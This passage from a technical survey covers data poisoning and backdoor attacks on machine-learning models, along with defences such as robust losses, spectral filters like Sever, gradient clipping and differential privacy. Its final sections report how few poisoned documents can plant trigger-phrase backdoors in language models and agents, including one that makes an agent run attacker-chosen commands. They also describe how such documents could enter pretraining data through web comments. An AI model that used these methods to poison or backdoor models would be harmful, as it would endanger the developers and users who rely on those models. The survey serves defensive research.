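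λ(q + ρ)²/(1 − ρ²)

to the penalty. Under the hinge loss, every increase in q lowers the loss on the m attack points, which all carry the trigger and the label +1. The triggered input changes class once m/n exceeds 2ρλ/(1 − ρ²). Under the ramp loss, the attack points' loss stays at the ceiling until q is above 0, so training ignores them until the saving is large enough to pay for the whole change. At the global minimum, this happens only when m/n exceeds 4ρλ/(1 − ρ²), exactly twice the hinge-loss figure.

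With n = 1,000, λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, the attacker needs 14 points against the hinge loss and 27 against the ramp loss. If the trigger is so faint that ρ = 0.9, these thresholds rise to 95 and 190. If the trigger moves the input far from all clean data, ρ is close to zero and so are both thresholds.

Even the doubling depends on finding the global minimum. Ramp-loss training usually starts from an ordinary SVM, and with 14 to 26 attack points in the example, that SVM already puts the triggered input in the attacker's class. The attack points then have positive margins, so the concave-convex procedure keeps them and stops at the poisoned model.

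The average-error guarantee for bounded losses does not rule out a backdoor either, because triggered inputs hardly ever occur in the clean distribution.

### Local majorities in regression

An attacker who controls a small share of the dataset can still control most of the points in one neighbourhood. In *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, Zhao and Wan (2023) studied an attacker who knows everything and can change the responses of m training points, but not their inputs. To predict the response at x, their estimator takes the training points within a distance h and chooses the value with the smallest weighted total Huber loss on them. The kernel is used only to set the weights.

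An attacker does more damage by concentrating the altered responses in one neighbourhood than by spreading them evenly, even if they remain a minority there. Suppose each neighbourhood holds a tenth of the data. Putting all the altered responses in one neighbourhood makes the prediction error there about ten times as large. The squared error is then about a hundred times as large, but only over a tenth of the input space, so the mean squared error over all inputs rises about tenfold.

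Zhao and Wan illustrate the breakdown with 10,000 points whose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true function is a sine wave, the noise has variance 1, and each neighbourhood holds about 1,000 points. When the attacker alters 500 responses, half around x = 0.25 and half around x = 0.75, unaltered points remain a clear majority everywhere and the estimate stays close to the true curve. When the attacker alters 2,000 responses, the attack points form the majority around both places and the estimate develops large spikes, although 80% of the data is still unaltered. A bounded loss would not solve this, because the two groups cannot be told apart from the nearby responses alone.

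Zhao and Wan use the surrounding data to correct the first estimate. They assume that the true function is no steeper than a known limit, and replace the estimate with the closest function that stays within this limit. They measure closeness by adding up the absolute differences between the two functions. Squared differences would give a tall spike more influence on the corrected curve.

The correction was tested on simulated data with up to half of the 10,000 responses altered. When the attack was concentrated around two random places, the Huber estimate was only somewhat better than ordinary kernel regression, while the corrected version performed well.

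The correction cannot remove all the damage. An attacker can imitate a genuine bump in the function by altering responses in a small region. If the steepness limit and the noise are both about 1, a bump of height r must be about r wide, so with d features it covers a share of roughly rᵈ of the data. Passing the bump off as real means altering about a share r of the responses there. An attacker who controls a share m/n can therefore afford a height of about

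(m/n)^(1/(d + 1)).

Zhao and Wan prove that no estimator can keep its largest error below this order. Leaving out constants, this lower bound is 0.1 with one feature and 0.46 with five when 1% of the data is poisoned. For mean squared error, the corrected estimator comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

The method suits data with few features. In the experiments with two features, Zhao and Wan computed the correction on a grid of 20 × 20 points. The same resolution with ten features would require about ten trillion points. The correction would also flatten a real peak steeper than the assumed limit.

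### How few changed examples can be enough

An attacker who targets one input may need only a vanishing share of a large dataset. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a result of this kind for every deterministic learner, meaning one that always produces the same model from the same data. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the learner misclassifies a chosen test input with probability p over the random choice of training set. Then there is an attacker who raises this probability to at least 1 − γ by changing at most

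**√(n·ln(1/(pγ)))**

examples. The attacker sees the whole training set and knows the test input, but every replacement example has its correct label.

With p = γ = 1%, the formula gives 96 out of 1,000 examples (9.6%), but only 3,035 out of a million (0.3%).

Coin tosses show why the square root appears. The number of heads in a million tosses has a standard deviation of 500, so it reaches 501,163 about 1% of the time. In 99% of sequences it is at least 498,837, so changing 2,326 tosses is enough to bring almost any sequence up to 501,163 heads. The proof applies the same idea to training sets. If a share p of training sets produces a model that errs on the chosen input, nearly every other training set differs from one of those in only a few thousand examples.

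The theorem requires p to be above zero, and the attacker's budget grows as p shrinks, so bounded influence can help by making p very small. For example, in an SVM with an RBF kernel, no offset, λ = 0.1 and a million training points, replacing one point moves a prediction by at most 0.00001. If the average prediction for the chosen input is 0.5 in the right direction, the chance of an error is at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, by a standard inequality for functions of independent samples. The theorem then guarantees a successful attack only if the attacker can change at least 70,700 examples, about 7% of the data. The stability bound shows directly that moving a prediction by 0.5 takes at least 50,000 replacements.

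Inputs close to the decision boundary don't have this protection, because their clean error probability may be several per cent. As with the earlier bounds, the protection also weakens if λ shrinks as the dataset grows.

The theorem proves that an attack exists but does not provide a fast way to find it. The attacker in the proof must find a nearby training set that leads to the error, which may require unlimited computing time.

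### Small pushes in the same direction

When data have many features, attack points can do harm without being close together or unusually far from the centre of the data. Estimating a mean is the simplest example. Suppose honest points come from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. A typical honest point lies about √d from the mean, as in the earlier example with independent features.

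A defender can safely delete or clip points that lie much further from the mean than √d, the ordinary distance for honest data in d dimensions. The algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins with a step of this kind, which removes no honest points. An attacker can respond by placing a share ε of the data at distance √d, all in one direction. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that this moves the sample mean by about ε√d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, every attack point lies at the ordinary distance of 100, and together they move the mean by 1, which is one standard deviation in the attacker's chosen direction.

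Limiting each point's influence more tightly does not solve the problem. The geometric median is the position with the smallest total distance to all the data, and every point pulls on it with the same strength, however far away it is. If the estimate is off by δ, the honest points lie on nearly all sides of it, so their pulls almost cancel and leave an average pull of only δ/√d back towards the true mean. The attack points all pull the other way with a combined strength of ε, so the two sides balance at δ = ε√d, which is again 1. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error of about 0.013 per coordinate, which over 10,000 coordinates puts the estimate a distance of 1.3 from the true mean.

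A redescending loss based on distance fails for the same reason. The attack points are exactly as far from the centre as typical honest points, so any rule that weights points only by this distance gives an attack point the same weight as a typical honest one.

### Testing points together

The attack is easy to see when the defender looks at all the points at once. In the example, 1% of the data lies 100 units out along one direction and adds about 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the variance in that direction, compared with a variance of 1 for the honest data. The defender does not need to know the direction in advance, because the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix is the direction of greatest variance.

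The attacker cannot avoid this test and still do much damage. To move the mean by δ, a share ε of the points must lie an average of δ/ε from it in the direction of the shift, which adds at least δ²/ε to the variance. If 1% of the points are poisoned, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations doubles the variance and is easy to detect, while a shift of 0.02 raises it by only 4%. Attack points scattered in random directions are much harder to find, but their effects mostly cancel.

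Diakonikolas and Kane describe a filter that repeats this test. It finds the direction with the largest variance, removes points that lie too far along it, and repeats until no direction has an unusually large variance. The filter may delete honest points too, as long as it tends to delete more attack points than honest ones. The table compares the size of the errors at ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and sampling error.

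| Method | Error | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to length √d | ε√d | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Joint test, Gaussian-like data | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Joint test, variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lower limit for any method, Gaussian data | ε | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Sampling error still depends on the dimension. Even with no poisoning, the sample mean of a million points in 10,000 dimensions is off by about 0.1.

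Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested a filter of this type on simulated data with 10% poison and 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of simple pruning and of the geometric median grew with the dimension. The filter's error stayed almost the same as the error from averaging only the honest points.

They also tested a version of the filter for covariance on genetic data from Europeans. In the clean data, a plot of the two main directions of variation resembles a map of Europe. Adding noise points destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some genuine data points, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey, who were few in the data. A joint test can therefore remove a small group of genuine points as if they were an attack.

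### Filtering the pushes on a trained model

The same test works on a trained model if the defender applies it to the points' loss gradients, which describe their pushes. Sever, one of the defences in the earlier regression tests, works this way. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, describe the steps:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at each training point and subtract the average gradient.
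3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove the points with the highest scores, retrain and repeat.

To move the model far, attack points must have large gradients that point the same way, so they should get high scores. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that Sever finds a model at which the average clean gradient is at most of order σ√ε, where σ² is the largest variance of the honest gradients in any direction. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features unless σ grows with it. The guarantee for the hinge and logistic losses is weaker. With enough data, and if not too many inputs lie near any plane, the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. When 1% of the data is poisoned, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32.

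Sever did better in experiments than this suggests. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it with a linear SVM on 4,137 Enron emails with 5,116 features, using the attack of Koh and colleagues with many settings. Without poison, the test error was 3%. With 1% poison, Sever's worst-case error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the competing defences, which included removing points with a high loss or a large gradient.

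With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some attack points had escaped removal because the SVM classified them correctly beyond the margin, so they had no gradient and a low score. After Sever removed other attack points and retrained, the model no longer fitted the remaining ones, and their scores rose. These tests had used two rounds of Sever. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused trouble.

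A regression experiment shows how many small pushes can cancel the pull of the honest data. A linear model predicted the biological activity of 3,084 chemical compounds from 410 features. When the model's weights are all zero, the honest points' total pull on it is Σyᵢxᵢ. The attacker divided an equal and opposite pull among many attack points, so that training would give weights close to zero. These points had distances and losses much like those of the honest points. With 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51–2.33 for the other defences. Most of the others did worse than no defence because they mainly removed honest points, which increased the attacker's share of the remaining data.

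These tests favoured Sever in two ways. The number of points it removed depended on the true amount of poison, as it did for the DBSCAN filter. The attack on the SVM was also not designed to get past Sever, although Diakonikolas and colleagues reported the settings that hurt Sever most.

### A faster joint filter

A joint filter needs the direction of largest variance, and finding it takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier filters with dimension-free guarantees took time at least proportional to nd² for n gradients of d dimensions, and that d often exceeds a billion in modern neural networks. The paper's method, RandEigen, takes time proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. It replaces the ordinary average of the gradients at each training step.

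RandEigen first multiplies the gradients by a random matrix that reduces their dimension but approximately preserves the distances between them. With the paper's settings, a billion dimensions become about 2,000. It then finds the direction of largest variance in this smaller space and removes points at random, with higher probability the further out they lie. Earlier filters stopped when the variance fell below a threshold, which the defender had to estimate from clean data. RandEigen stops when the largest variance no longer changes much between rounds, so it needs no such estimate.

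Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen ran about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter in 1,000 dimensions, and more than 300 times as fast above 8,000. It withstood the ten attacks they tried, including one designed to place points just inside a fixed threshold. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

The proven guarantee is much looser than these results. For contamination below 1/12, the expected error of the version without random projection is at most √20·(2/ε + 2) times the honest data's largest standard deviation in any direction. This bound does not depend on the dimension d, but at ε = 0.01 it is about 900 standard deviations. An error of ε√d would exceed it only above about eight billion dimensions. The evidence for RandEigen is therefore mainly experimental.

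### Clusters can escape joint filters

A joint filter detects attack points that move an average a long way, but a cluster can change one prediction without moving the average far. Under an RBF kernel, where Φ(x) has length 1, a cluster that makes up 2% of the data adds at most about 0.02 to the variance in any direction. An equally small group of unusual honest points can add just as much. In the earlier ramp-loss example, a cluster of that size was enough to shift its target by a full margin. Sever also has difficulty detecting such a cluster once the model fits it well, because the attack points' gradients are then small.

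Granziol examined a different test, which looks for directions in which a small change to the input sharply changes the loss. For an RBF kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), let r be the distance between the triggered input and the attack cluster. If the attack shifts the prediction by Δ, the main part of the loss's curvature at the triggered input is

(r²/ℓ⁴)·Δ².

The cluster of forty points from the first example shifts the prediction by 0.49 at a distance of r = ℓ. At r = ℓ/10, it shifts the prediction by 0.80, but the curvature is only about a thirty-seventh as large, so the more effective attack is also harder to detect from the curvature.

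Granziol found signs of the same effect in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 1% of the data poisoned. In the features just before the network's final layer, the averages of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the average of the attacker's target class. Adding the trigger to their images reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. In further experiments, the attack was effective at some poisoning levels too low for the curvature test to reveal the trigger. However, the triggered images were not identical in feature space, and Granziol did not measure how much this affects the theory.

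## Does limiting influence protect neural networks and language models?

The guarantees for kernel methods assume that the designer fixes the feature map Φ before training. A neural network learns its features from the training data, so an attacker can influence both the features and the weights applied to them. Network designers therefore limit influence in other ways, such as clipping gradients, adding noise or capping the loss.

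### Why the kernel guarantees do not carry over

Yeh and colleagues proved that the sum-of-pushes formula still describes a network's last layer. Φ(x) is then the output of the layers below, which depends on the poisoned data. Under an RBF kernel, a triggered image's similarity to the clean image it was made from limits a backdoor. A network can remove that similarity by learning features that respond strongly to the trigger. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 experiment, a plot of the main directions of variation in the pixels did not separate one class's triggered images from its clean ones, so the shift towards the target class came from the learned features.

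A network's features also have no fixed maximum length. Doubling a layer's weights can double the length of its features, so κ can grow during training. The designer can rescale the features to length 1, but the attacker still influences which inputs get similar features.

Finally, training does not lead to a unique optimum. Two runs on the same clean data can end at different weights because they started from different random weights, so the distance between a clean and a poisoned model no longer measures only the effect of the attack.

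The kernel theory extends to some networks whose features barely change during training. In *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) studied two-layer networks so wide that every weight stays close to its random starting value. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model on fixed features. They assume that a margin γ separates the classes in this feature space and that every input has length 1. If the attacker alters inputs but not labels, ordinary training still succeeds as long as the total length of the alterations is at most about γ²√n. With γ = 0.1 and n = 1 million training examples, this limit is 10, ignoring constants. The network also needs on the order of ln²(n)/γ⁸ hidden units, or about 20 billion in this example.

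The theorem also sets an upper limit on the width, which is unusual for results of this kind, and this limit falls as the attack grows. In experiments with poisoned data, Wang and colleagues found that test accuracy rose and then fell as the networks became wider.

Granziol tried to restore some of the smoothness of a wide kernel by penalising the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an RBF kernel, this penalty has much the same effect as a larger kernel width. In deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty reduced the attack's success but always reduced test accuracy too. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images helped considerably, but only when combined with the penalty.

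### Clipping each example's gradient

Training usually moves a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction opposite to the average loss gradient of a batch of examples. *Per-example clipping* shortens any example's gradient longer than a limit C to length C before averaging. With a batch of b examples and a step size η, no example can then move the weights by more than ηC/b in one step. The limit C corresponds to κL, the limit on slope times feature length in a kernel method.

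Training software often clips the average gradient of a batch rather than each example's gradient, which limits only the length of the step. If one poisoned example has a gradient of length 1,000 and 99 clean ones have gradients of length 1, the poisoned example still largely determines the step's direction.

Even with per-example clipping, the small effects of poisoned examples can accumulate. Suppose 1% of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, and training uses batches of 500 with learning rate η = 0.1 and clipping threshold C = 1. An average batch contains five poisoned examples, which together can move the weights by up to 0.001 in one step. After 100 passes through the data, or 10,000 steps, these movements can total as much as 10.

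With a smooth convex loss and a penalty λ‖w‖², the accumulation stops. If the steps are small enough, each one shrinks the gap between the clean and the poisoned weights by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ, and replacing a share ε of the data adds at most 2ηεC. The gap therefore cannot grow beyond the point where the two effects balance:

**gap ≤ εC/λ.**

This is the stability bound for kernel methods with C in place of κL. A network's loss is not convex, so a training step can push two sets of weights further apart even when both use the same batch. If each step widened the gap by 0.1%, 10,000 steps would multiply an early gap by about 22,000. The limit on a single step would then constrain the final network very little.

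### Clipping and label noise

Clipping also does not, in general, protect against wrong labels, even for linear models. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) showed that clipping a single example's gradient is equivalent to changing the loss. For a linear model whose inputs all have the same length, clipping replaces the steep part of the loss with a straight line, much as Huber's loss does with the squared loss.

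The new loss has a bounded slope but is still convex, so Long and Servedio's construction, in which random label noise defeats convex losses, applies to it. Menon and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from such a dataset with 45% of the labels flipped. The logistic loss did badly with and without this kind of clipping.

Their alternative changes a different part of the loss. A classification network usually turns its scores into probabilities and minimises the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the given label. Menon and colleagues limit the slope of −log p with respect to p to a maximum of τ. Where p falls below 1/τ, the loss becomes

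1 + log τ − τp.

This loss never exceeds 1 + log τ, which is 1.7 for τ = 2 and 3.3 for τ = 10. It also redescends. When the network's score for a label is very low, p is close to zero and hardly changes with the score, so the example has little influence on training.

*Generalised cross-entropy*, (1 − p^α)/α, is a similar loss with a maximum of 1/α. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as α approaches zero. At α = 1 it is the linear loss 1 − p, which is symmetric and so in theory tolerates uniform label noise.

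Menon and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They replaced a share of the labels at random and measured accuracy on clean test data:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 60% noise | CIFAR-100, no noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4% | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66.6% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
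| Cross-entropy, batch gradient clipped | 88.3% | 56.7% | 44.2% | 28.8% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Linear loss | 91.3% | 83.8% | 69.3% | 12.1% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, α = 0.7 | 91.7% | 80.8% | 60.0% | 70.1% | 52.0% | 29.9% |
| Cross-entropy with limited slope in p | 91.6% | 83.6% | 72.2% | 66.2% | 44.4% | 18.5% |

Clipping reduced accuracy in five of the six settings. The bounded losses did much better on noisy CIFAR-10, but networks trained with the linear loss hardly learned CIFAR-100 even without noise.

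The linear loss underfits because it gives little weight to examples the network fits badly, which at the start of training are nearly all of them. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability p of about 0.01. An example's pull on its label's score is then 0.99 under cross-entropy (1 − p), 0.04 under generalised cross-entropy (p^α(1 − p)) and 0.01 under the linear loss (p(1 − p)). With 10 classes, the pulls start at 0.9, 0.18 and 0.09, so the linear loss is at less of a disadvantage.

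A designer can also cap the network's scores, which limits how large the cross-entropy can become. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2022) reports that this method, LogitClip, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.4% to 86.6% when the label noise depended on the input. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found LogitClip sensitive to the choice of cap. It proposes a loss that twice applies the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. In tests with 60% label noise, the gradients from mislabelled examples stayed small throughout the first 20 passes through the data.

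These tests used label noise, not planned attacks. The average-error guarantee for bounded losses applies to networks in principle, but a large network can fit both clean and poisoned points. The allowance for the difference between training and test loss is then usually too large for the guarantee to be useful. A loss ceiling also doesn't protect against backdoor points that the network fits well.

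### Clipping plus noise

Adding random noise to the clipped gradients can turn the limit on each step into a guarantee for the whole training run. This method, DP-SGD, provides *differential privacy*, which researchers developed to stop models from revealing individual training records. If two training sets differ in one example, the simplest form of differential privacy ensures that the probability of producing any given kind of model differs between them by a factor of at most e^ε_DP. Most texts call this privacy parameter ε, but here ε is the contamination fraction. A smaller ε_DP means stronger privacy and, for the same method and data, more noise.

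Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a guarantee against poisoning. Let p be the probability that training on the clean data produces a model that makes the error the attacker wants. Changing one example raises this probability to at most e^ε_DP·p. Changing a second multiplies the limit by e^ε_DP again, so after k changes

**probability of the error ≤ e^(k·ε_DP)·p.**

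The probability of avoiding the error likewise cannot fall below e^(−k·ε_DP)·(1 − p). The table uses whichever limit is tighter and assumes p = 1%.

| Privacy parameter | 1 poisoned example | 10 poisoned examples | 100 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε_DP = 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | over 99.99% |
| ε_DP = 1 | 2.7% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| ε_DP = 8 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

To raise the probability of the error from 1% to 50%, an attacker must change at least 40 examples at ε_DP = 0.1 and at least 4 at ε_DP = 1. At ε_DP = 8, the theorem does not rule out success with a single example.

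The bound depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. More clean data helps only because it lets the designer reach a smaller ε_DP with the same amount of noise.

DP-SGD satisfies a slightly weaker form of privacy, which allows an extra probability δ for each change. With δ = 0.00001 and ε_DP = 0.1, this adds only 0.016 percentage points to the limit for ten poisoned examples.

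Ma and colleagues tested differentially private logistic and ridge regression, not neural networks. On 1,598 wines with ε_DP = 1, changing 100 examples pushed the prediction for a low-quality wine towards a high rating. Their attacks generally did less damage than the theorem allows, so either differential privacy protects better than the theorem guarantees or stronger attacks exist.

### How much protection DP-SGD gives networks

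Hong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, retrained an existing model on poisoned data. A one-shot targeted attack succeeded 46.6% of the time with ordinary retraining and 17.8% with DP-SGD. Ordinary retraining of a privately trained model reduced success to 16.7%. When the attacker could keep adding points, starting from a privately trained model did not reduce the success rate, but it raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.79 to 3.47.

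The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) uses these experiments to explain the effect. Poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and the gradients point in different directions. Clipping reduces the difference in length, and noise obscures the difference in direction.

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes early results from using DP-SGD against backdoors as not promising, and cites Jagielski and Oprea's argument that differential privacy alone is not a defence against poisoning.

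In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD on a three-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned records, about 0.1% of the training set, but not one planted with 3,367, about 5%. It also reduced the model's accuracy at both ε_DP = 8 and ε_DP = 1. The measured protection against 67 records was much better than the theorem guarantees, since it guarantees none at either setting.

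### Certificates for individual predictions

The same theory can certify a prediction if the designer trains many private models and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are two classes and 99% of the models that private training could produce choose the same one. At ε_DP = 0.1, the majority is guaranteed to survive changes to as many as 39 training examples. At ε_DP = 1 the guarantee covers only three, and at ε_DP = 8 it covers none. The designer has to estimate the 99% figure, which takes many training runs.

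Deep Partition Aggregation limits each training example's influence without adding noise. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each and has the networks vote. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 250 networks vote 200 to 50, the attacker needs at least 75 poisoned examples to overturn the result. The method works with any kind of network, but each one trains on very little data. If 50,000 examples are divided into 250 parts, each network gets only 200.

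In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the test input as well as the training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore adds noise to the test input too, and combines the guarantees for training and testing into one certificate. The paper demonstrates the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using DP-SGD and Deep Partition Aggregation.

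Other certificates work with ordinary training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) calculates a range for every weight that covers all the values an attacker could have produced, and updates these ranges at each training step. Clipping keeps the ranges finite even if the attacker can choose any input. But the ranges tend to widen with every step because small effects accumulate even under clipping, so long training runs are hard to certify.

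*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses kernels to certify the robustness of neural networks. An extremely wide network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Training such a network with the hinge loss amounts to training an SVM, and a mixed-integer solver can then search for the worst possible attack. The certificate applies to real networks only to the extent that they resemble the infinitely wide one, and the search is practical only for small training sets.

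### Limits on participants in federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send weight updates to a server, which averages them. The server can clip each update to a maximum length C. An attacker who controls 10 of 1,000 participants can then contribute at most 0.01C to the average in each round, however many poisoned examples those participants hold. These contributions can still add up over many rounds, since updates of ordinary length can all push in the same direction.

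The noise added for differential privacy can help or hinder the defender. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studied backdoors in federated learning with differential privacy at ε_DP = 1. When the server used no other defence, attackers who added the required noise succeeded much less often than those who left it out. However, leaving it out made the malicious updates statistically distinguishable, so several existing defences could detect and suppress them. Adding the noise could hide the backdoor from such defences.

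### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

Defences that rely on a small contamination fraction may offer little protection to large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked reliably with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

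Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success of an attack on an eight-billion-parameter model.

In an SVM with a bounded kernel and a fixed λ, by contrast, m attack points can move a prediction by at most mκ²L/(λn), so 20 times as much data cuts the limit to a twentieth. The language models behaved more like an SVM whose λ falls in proportion to 1/n, so that each training point keeps the same maximum weight as the dataset grows. This is only an analogy, but it shows why attack points can have a large effect even when they make up a small share of the data.

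A filter therefore has to reduce the number of poisoned documents, not just their share of the dataset. If 100 poisoned documents do no harm and an attacker inserts 2,500, the filter must remove at least 96% of them, however large the dataset is.

Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. If so, clipping might increase that number, but it would not limit how many such steps an attacker can get. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

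### How far the near-constant number holds

*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar threshold when fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model to use software tools. In 161 runs, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The poisoned share of the data did not predict whether the attack worked, but clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden when the trigger was absent.

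The number needed depends heavily on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, and after further training on clean data, it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest, which had four billion parameters.

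With a different trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents. In the largest model, the attack then succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20%, with a single training run at each poison level. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, but 2,500 were barely enough for this more complex action. The near-constant number of documents is therefore not a universal threshold, and a larger share of poison clearly helped the attacker here.

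An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text added to a web page as a comment has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, the attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents included, which they consider feasible with automation.

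### When the share still matters

The contamination fraction still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on randomly corrupted text and found that the damage to their prediction of clean text grew roughly as a power of the contamination fraction.

They also analysed a simple regression model in which clipping involves a trade-off. Suppose the clean data contain rare large values, and the probability of a value above t is t^(−q). Clipping at a level τ loses a clean signal of order τ^(1 − q), while the poison can contribute up to order ετ. The best choice of τ balances the two, and with plenty of data the extra error is of order

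ε^(2 − 2/q).

If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the extra error is of order ε^(q/(q + 2)) instead. With q = 3 and 1% poison, this is 0.063, compared with 0.002 for the earlier expression, leaving out constants. Clipping therefore protects less well when the model has many features relative to the data. Halder and colleagues hypothesise that limited training time has a similar effect to clipping in language models.

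### Redescending losses for human preferences

Developers also train language models on human judgements, which can be mistaken or malicious. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each training example is a pair of answers with a label for the one a person preferred. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−h)), where the margin h measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does. If someone swaps the label on a pair that the model judges confidently, h becomes large and negative, and the pair's weight in the gradient is close to its maximum.

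Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose a loss called Hölder-DPO and prove that it redescends, so such a pair eventually loses its influence. They also use the method to find mislabelled pairs, and report that removing them from a widely used Anthropic dataset improved the models trained on it.

Hölder-DPO suits mistakes that contradict most of the other judgements, not backdoor pairs that the model already fits well.
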